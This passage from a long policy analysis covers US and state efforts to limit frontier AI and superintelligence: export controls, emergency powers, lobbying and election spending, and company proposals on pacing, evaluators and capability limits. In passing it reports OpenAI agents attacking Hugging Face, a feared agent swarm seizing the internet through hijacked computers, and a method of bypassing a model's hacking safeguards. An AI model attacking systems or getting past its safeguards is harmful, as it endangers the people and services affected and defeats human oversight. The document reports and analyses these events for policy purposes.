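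The legal basis was export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed letter", a notice from the Commerce Department that tells a company it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022 to restrict sales of its best AI chips to China. The department does not have to consult the public or publish the letter first. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could cover foreign employees in San Francisco. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

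National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards against hacking. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the company also argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was objecting, but a supporter of the pledge could read this as a description of how much power the government already has.

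Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert. It had already authorised release to some trusted partners. Eighteen days was too little time to settle the legal questions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discusses several of them and notes that the government never disclosed the order. One is whether a customer who types questions into a model on an American server has received an export, since Commerce had earlier advised that selling access to computing power was not an export. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company would have difficulty challenging such an order.

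If a president pledged tomorrow that nobody in the United States would build superintelligence, he could send a letter like this to every frontier company and then grant licences only to those that agreed not to train above a compute threshold. All the large companies sell abroad and employ many foreign researchers, so refusing would be very expensive. The letter would raise both the chance of punishment and the loss from it, without a vote in Congress.

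The plan has serious weaknesses. Export controls apply to what foreigners receive, so a company could staff its superintelligence project with only Americans and sell nothing until it was finished. The order of 12 June did not require Anthropic to delete the models or stop training new ones. Using export licences to control domestic research would also invite the argument that Commerce was exceeding its powers. The government can withdraw a letter as quickly and quietly as it sends one, so foreign governments would have little reason to believe the restriction would last.

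### Emergency powers

Other federal powers are broader but less certain. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has to renew periodically, lets a president direct materials and services towards national defence. Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. A president might try to use the act to direct computing power away from a forbidden training run, but no court has ruled on whether that would be legal.

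The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Many AI companies have foreign investors, which might be enough for the act to apply. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs, and judges could be just as reluctant to let a president use it to stop American companies from doing research at home.

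A presidential order to stop a training run, with no statute behind it, would probably fail in court. In the leading case on emergency orders to private industry, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no authority to do it without Congress. An order to stop a training run might still cause a delay if the courts left it in place while they decided. Truman kept the mills for most of eight weeks, and a delay that long could matter in AI development. David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks".

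## How lobbying and election money shape government promises

Existing rules set no limit on how capable an AI system may become, and several frontier companies have spent heavily to influence future rules. The effect of that spending is harder to show. Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, before the industry had its own super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) and before its lobbying budgets grew. Companies that lobby a president who already agrees with them might have got the same result without lobbying.

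The most convincing evidence of influence is a case where an official wanted one thing, heard a company's objection, and then moved toward what the company had asked for. Most reports on lobbying show only that a company spent money and later liked the result.

### Registered lobbying

US law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The latest reports cover July to September 2026. Meta spent the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) gives the figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (digi.no), a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, gives totals for Google and Microsoft for the first half of the year.

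| Company | Reported federal lobbying | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September |
| Google | About $6.5 million | January–June |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | January–June |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September |

The younger companies are catching up in lobbying spending. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), while OpenAI first passed $1 million in a quarter in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, then a record. Over the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI spent about $3.8 million and Anthropic about $5.6 million.

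The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, gives a higher estimate. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The figures in the table total $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a tax-code definition of lobbying but does not explain how that would add $1.7 million, so the lower figure is safer to cite.

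These sums are small for such companies. Eleven technology companies and their trade associations together spent $20 million in the first quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Meta's third-quarter lobbying cost about as much as 23 minutes of its planned capital spending this year.

The reports also leave a lot out. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying do not have to register, so a chief executive can talk to a president without being named in them. Britain's register covers only lobbyists for hire and records no spending, so there is no comparable figure for Google DeepMind's efforts to influence Andy Burnham's government.

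Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on, but not which side they took. According to UA.News, Anthropic's list included child safety, export controls, Trump's order renaming AI and the electricity costs of data centres. OpenAI's included copyright, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information. Neither list, as UA.News reports it, mentions a ban on superintelligence. Timing may explain this, since Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill a week before the quarter ended. The reports due in January will be more informative.

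Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly warns that declared spending does not show that lobbying changed any decision. Political scientists have also had trouble showing that it does. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington, starting in 1999, and found that the money on each side was a poor predictor of who won. Most policies stayed as they were, and the team argued that existing policy already reflects the past balance of power. AI has few rules now, so a company that wants no limits on capability mostly needs policy to stay as it is.

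Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research and draft text that busy offices could not produce themselves, and rarely try to convert opponents. If they are right, lobbying can change how much a friendly legislator gets done without changing anyone's mind.

Lobbying can be profitable even if its effect is tiny. Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy bills in Congress estimated that lobbying barely changed a bill's chance of passing, yet returned more than 130% on average because so much money was at stake. If the company from the earlier example, which stood to gain $14 billion by continuing towards superintelligence, spent $6 million a year on lobbying, it would break even by cutting the chance of a ban by about 0.04 percentage points. No study could detect a change that small, so the lack of a measured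 effect does not show that the companies are wasting their money.

### Election money

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light federal rules. Public First, founded a few months later to oppose it, wants stricter ones. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published days after the vote.

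| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 (two races still open) | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is not true of the super PACs, where the network asking for stricter rules spent more. He is closer to right about individual donors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. These donors have many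 interests besides AI, so not all of this money should be counted as opposing regulation.

Neither network campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, and NDTV Profit describes both as unabashed promoters of AI. Voters and candidates therefore saw well-funded arguments about how strictly to regulate the companies, but not about whether the companies should stop trying to build superintelligence.

Leading the Future's 41 wins are less impressive than they look, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. On election night, White's tracker *Election results*, which combines AI and cryptocurrency money, showed that spending in the primaries had achieved its goal in 80 of 88 seats. Only 72% of that money was on the winning side, so the spending was less successful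 in the more expensive contests. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans with AI super PAC backing lost. This is consistent with the 41 wins only if Stan's count leaves out many of the primary winners.

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, lost after the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race by Sledge's count. The result is poor evidence that advertising decided the outcome, because Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and its side lost. Leading the Future could still claim to have punished a legislator for regulating AI.

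Leading the Future also lost support over its attack on Bores. After OpenAI staff protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The RAISE Act still takes effect on 1 January.

In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* also lists defeats in Montana and North Carolina. It reports that the network had put $27.4 million into primaries because it thought money worked better there. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments supports that view. It found that campaign contact persuaded almost nobody in general elections, when voters can go by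 party, but could work in primaries.

Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support afterwards. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming Republican governor, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal guardrails. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and legislators' votes. In three-quarters of the cases, the money had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one.

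Public backing from the industry may hurt a candidate. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate helped by AI super PACs, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). Data for Progress is a progressive firm, and people are bad at predicting their own votes. But the super PAC networks seem to have reached the same conclusion, since their spending fell from $50.7 million in the primaries to about $8.5 million in the period before the general election.

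Public First backed Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Both won seats in the House, where they will help write federal law. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

The industry's remaining advantage is that blocking a law is easier than passing one. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators could block a ban on superintelligence, and 34 could sustain a veto of one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cited the 60-vote rule after the election.

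### How company requests changed the text

Legislation leaves better evidence of influence than elections do, because anyone can compare drafts of a bill. The clearest case is California's SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a way to shut these models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued a company for unsafe practices before any disaster happened.

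Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July 2024 and offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. Its objections included penalties before any harm had occurred and a new state agency for frontier models. In August a committee removed the agency and most of the power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener credited Anthropic and others in the industry for the amendments. This is close to proof that a company changed a rule, since Wiener had wanted the stronger version. But he also needed votes to get the bill out of committee, and might have had to weaken it anyway.

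Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, but so had Nancy Pelosi and some academic researchers. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and he had worried publicly about a chilling effect on the industry. Company lobbying may have helped persuade him, but he also had his own reasons for a veto, since most of these companies are based in California.

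Wiener then introduced a milder bill, SB 53, based largely on a report by an expert group Newsom had appointed. The new bill dropped the shutdown requirement and the liability for disasters, and legislators also removed a duty to hire outside auditors. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The companies had less to fight this time because Wiener had already left out most of what they had objected to. The small amount of lobbying on SB 53 is therefore a poor guide to the industry's influence over it.

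TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties. The European Parliament's text that month still regulated such models, but under separate, lighter rules. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and many officials had doubts of their own, so OpenAI's influence on the text is unclear.

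In November 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. This was close to what Mistral wanted, a French start-up whose shareholders included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. But President Emmanuel Macron already wanted a European competitor to the American companies, so France might have taken this position anyway. The three governments lost most of the argument, and the final act includes binding duties for the largest models.

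### Preemption

Many companies would rather deal with one national law than with 50 state ones, and some want Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, which is known as preemption. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed relief from state rules in exchange for cooperating with the federal government. That May, the House passed a ten-year freeze on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

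That vote is strong evidence that the industry could not get preemption from Congress at the time. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in early December 2025. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Besides the lawsuits against states, the order told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. It also called for a federal law to override state rules, with exceptions that included child safety.

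A draft bill in Congress would go further by overriding, for three years, any state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models," according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws to AI companies, and injured people could still sue under common law. But California, New York and Illinois probably could not enforce much of what they now require of frontier developers.

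In return, Congress would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, hire a licensed auditor and report serious incidents. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a company that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Supporters of transparency might reasonably accept that trade.

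Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would lose more from the draft bill. California could do a great deal to stop superintelligence by itself, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But the bill would override a California law against building it, because such a law would target the development of AI models. If the bill passed in mid-2027, states could not act until mid-2030, more than two years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. A short exception for state bans on superintelligence would solve this without changing the rest of the bill.

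Preemption is also the main dispute between the two super PAC networks, according to UA.News. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed on it (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Lobbying could matter most on this issue because many legislators seem undecided.

### Access to the president

Some executives can reach Trump without lobbyists. The head of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind Leading the Future, advises him on science and technology, according to the Los Angeles Times. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, in 2025 (The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*, 2026). Meta's main channel to the White House is its president, Dina Powell McCormick, who was a deputy national security adviser in Trump's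 first term (Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*).

Campaign donations can help people get meetings with senior officials. In an experiment Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members. When the group said these members were donors, senior officials attended three to four times as often. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any policy.

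A plan for a national AI regulator is a good recent test of how far access to officials can shape policy. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in a July essay, and some senior White House officials liked the idea. They modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost* describes FINRA as an industry-run body that polices more than 3,000 financial firms under a federal agency's supervision. The AI regulator would have examined advanced models before their wide release.

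Trump phoned Mark Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, and Zuckerberg told him he opposed the proposed AI watchdog. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which relays a Politico story, adds that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan but wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. The plan was still under review in early September. By the end of that month, Trump had signed the voluntary White House accord, and no regulator existed.

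This sequence suggests influence but does not prove it. Trump already disliked AI rules, and nobody has reported that the call changed his mind. Politico's sources were anonymous. The industry was also divided, because Google's best-known scientist had promoted the plan. Even the rejected option was mild. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, points out that the industry would have run either of the two bodies then under consideration, and that every binding federal review proposed so far had become voluntary.

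The drafting of the accord is better documented. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to the White House dinner for Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to the House speaker, Mike Johnson. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that the two men discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump on 29 September. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Politico confirmed the account with five people, two of whom said that Huang and government officials helped shape the text.

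A company subject to the accord therefore wrote most of its first draft, which probably explains why the accord has no penalties or deadline. But Trump had not asked for anything stricter, so the company's role does not show that he would otherwise have signed a stricter accord. Zuckerberg's access let him choose the contents of a promise that Trump was happy to make in almost any form.

Access to one administration becomes less useful when another party gains power. Since Democrats won both chambers of Congress, some people inside Meta have questioned whether Powell McCormick catered too much to Trump, according to Hindustan Times. Meta has hired prominent Democratic operatives. The next president will probably give little weight to a promise that depends on a friendship between the previous president and a few executives.

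### Campaigners and polls

Campaigners also write drafts for politicians. Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence in Britain began as a text by ControlAI, just as the accord began as a text by Zuckerberg. ControlAI published its draft under its own name, while Zuckerberg's part became known through anonymous sources. Trump signed the accord within a week of the dinner, but Burnham's government refused to back Sobel's bill.

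Some of the pro-safety money also comes from the industry. Public First is backed partly by Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that already does safety tests might gain from rules that cost its rivals more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with both that suspicion and a sincere belief that the risks are serious.

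Other campaigners want much more than Anthropic does. A new group, Irreplaceable, launched a campaign worth at least $1 million in early December to halt all frontier AI development, according to AP. It models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressive Democrats want presidential candidates to take up the superintelligence ban.

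The nuclear freeze movement is an instructive model. It brought perhaps a million people to a demonstration in New York in June 1982, and large majorities supported a freeze in polls. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it was not binding, and Ronald Reagan's government kept building new weapons. His government also became more interested in arms talks, perhaps partly because of the movement.

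Polls on superintelligence itself also find majorities for limits, though campaigners paid for the best-known ones:

- **Future of Life Institute, United States, 2025.** The 64% cited earlier combines people who thought "superhuman" AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it.
- **ControlAI, Britain, January 2025.** YouGov found that about 60% of adults would support outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.
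- **Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, United States, 2023.** In another YouGov poll, 63% thought regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence.

A sponsor's choice of question can affect a poll's result. People easily agree that dangerous technology should wait, but they might answer differently if the question added that China would carry on developing it or that a ban might delay new medicines.

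News organisations have asked broader questions. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The Standard reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. None of these results measures support for a ban on superintelligence, but they make the campaigners' figures more believable.

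Public opinion does not automatically become policy. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared survey answers with the outcomes of 1,779 policy proposals. Once they accounted for the preferences of wealthy people and organised interests, the views of average Americans made almost no difference. Critics replied that average and wealthy Americans agree on most issues, so their influence is hard to separate.

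Voters also seem to care more about what is being built near them. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes opposition to data centres as a factor in key races. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI money. If he is right, they will want to take visible action on AI. Restricting data centres or protecting children might satisfy most of those voters without affecting efforts to build superintelligence.

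### The promises that survive

The cases differ in how well they show influence, but they have similar results.

| Power or duty | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suing developers before a disaster | SB 1047, 2024 | A committee removed most of it |
| A way to shut models down | SB 1047, 2024 | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Legislators replaced it with disclosure duties |
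| Outside audits | SB 53, 2025 | Legislators removed it; Illinois later required audits |
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | SB 53, 2025 | Became law |
| Binding duties for the largest models | EU AI Act | Became law |
| Review of models before release | White House plan, August 2026 | No regulator yet; Trump signed a voluntary accord |

Duties to disclose, test and report tend to survive, sometimes with company support, while powers to stop a company before it has done any harm mostly fail. This pattern rests on only a few well-documented cases, and lobbying is not always the reason a proposal fails. But a promise that nobody will build superintelligence means nothing unless somebody can stop a company in advance, which is the kind of power that has mostly failed.

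A vague pledge would easily survive lobbying. If a government promised that superintelligence will "always remain under human control" through audits and regular meetings, the companies could keep building and might even help write the pledge. They would have more to lose from a more specific one. A compute threshold, a licence that officials could refuse or a power to switch off a training run would give them good reason to spend far more on lobbying and elections than they do now.

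Public anger can overcome that resistance for a while. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by the end of September Trump, who had dismissed guardrails, had signed an accord about them. Campaigners who have an enforceable text ready at such a moment would have a better chance than those who start drafting afterwards.

If a ban did pass, the companies would be the ones who needed 60 Senate votes to change the law. They could not count on getting them, because their 2025 attempt to override state laws ended with one vote in its favor.

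## What the companies offer to accept

In July 2024 Anthropic objected to a California bill that would have let the state penalise AI companies before they had done any harm. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a law that would let officials block a model before release, and in some cases before training. OpenAI published its own proposal for limits the same day. Both companies offer to build superintelligence more slowly or under conditions, but neither proposes a ban, and both want their competitors to face the same rules.

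### From the employees' letter to Amodei's first plan

Employees proposed pacing before executives took it up. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed in July, called for the ability to slow down, not for a decision to do so. A government could fund work on that ability for years without slowing anyone down.

Amodei borrowed the phrase on 12 September for *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that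 today's models are different, and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Under Amodei's three-step plan, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and also supported independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. But Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

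### The outline of 30 November

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), contains an early outline of a law for frontier companies. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes its five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
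2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, officials could block its release, training or internal use under a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
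5. An agency would set safety and security standards for given levels of capability, and could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a level without meeting its standard.

The coverage of training and internal use matters most to anyone worried about superintelligence. The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a model is on the market, and a company could build a superintelligence without selling it.

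The waiting period is the most novel part. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), a hostile column with a useful summary, adds that the waiting period would probably have narrow exceptions for safety and security work.

During the wait, the company would keep using its old model, so the delay to its research depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model would have made research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets the company back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. With a 90-day wait, the company loses 45 days if the new model doubles the speed of research and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore slows a company more as AI takes over more of the research, which is the rule's purpose.

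The wait would not by itself provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. At 45 days per generation, gaining a year would take eight generations of models. The rest would have to come from extensions and from officials blocking models.

Amodei's precedent for the evaluators is banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks. But when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems yet had not forced the bank to fix them in time. Evaluators inside an AI company would need a regulator willing to act on what they report.

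They would still improve on company reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz praises the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

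Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies that followed every federal rule would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. He argues that voluntary promises are not enough because one company that abandons them can endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

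Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that building it safely is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Worry about authoritarian states is a reason for the United States not to pause alone. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. He therefore wants to widen the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills he supports for that purpose: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the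 Chips Security Act.

None of this is an argument against a pause that China joined. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. Anthropic seemed more open to the idea in June, when it published *When AI builds itself*. Scientific American reported that the company had suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down.

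Many of the benefits could come from less capable systems. Dario Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely matters more, but he gives the least support for it. AP reports that last year he put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. He now writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Both can be true if companies are likely to make the wrong choices, but then readers need to know why they would make the right ones. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could not build AI safely. In February, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew one promise to stop.

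### OpenAI's rising limits

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Its 30 November proposal has more detail on limits and less on law. Altman and Greg Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, with the limits rising as safety techniques improve and "as human capabilities grow". Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

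That second principle is in one way stricter than Amodei's testing rule, because it would put the burden of proof on the developer. Under Amodei's rule, officials would have to find an unacceptable risk before blocking a model. But OpenAI names no regulator or penalty. It describes developers working together on common standards, and leaves "society" to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people.

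OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that the model gives to each correct next word or part of a word. If a model typically gives the right word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it.

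Perplexity would make a poor legal limit, though it is easy to measure. The score depends on the chosen text, and a developer can improve it by training on similar material. Much recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from later training by trial and error, which can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Models probably already predict text better than most people, so beating people on this measure would not show that a model is superintelligent. OpenAI does want to use other evaluations alongside it.

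For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. This is sensible because a developer has to notice bad behaviour before it can correct it. But Nat Purser, who works on US policy at a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. A strict test could therefore delay progress for a long time, and the companies would have a strong interest in a lenient one.

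### Meta's position on computing power

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has called for laboratories to reserve the "vast majority" of their computing power for people and customers. This would limit the share of computing power available for other uses, but the amount could still grow. A company allowed to use 10% of its chips for self-improvement could use 100,000 out of a million today, and 300,000 once it owned three million. The categories also overlap. Training a model to write better code helps both customers and AI researchers, so Meta could count it as serving customers. The proposal would also restrict Meta less than a start-up with no customers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc.

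### The antitrust request

Antitrust law could stop companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He did not use the word "antitrust" in that passage or draft an exemption. OpenAI's lobbying reports explicitly list antitrust protection for sharing information.

Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended a joint delay of their models on safety grounds would be making a similar claim.

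Congress can grant exemptions from antitrust law, and in 2015 it did so for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence if they cooperate under an agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Medical suppliers cooperated under such an agreement in 2020, during the pandemic.

An exemption for sharing safety information would be fairly harmless. An exemption for slowing down together needs more care, because companies that can agree on who builds what, and when, can also keep out newcomers. This exemption would also not require anyone to slow down, so a company could leave the agreement when it was about to win.

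A law imposing the limit directly would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. The companies also don't need permission to lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the lobbyists want to hurt a competitor.

### How far this is from a pledge

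| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would decide | Could a company still build superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet; it would develop tools for slowing AI | Governments, later | Yes |
| Amodei's outline | Speed, and models that fail safety standards | A government agency | Yes, if it met the agency's standards |
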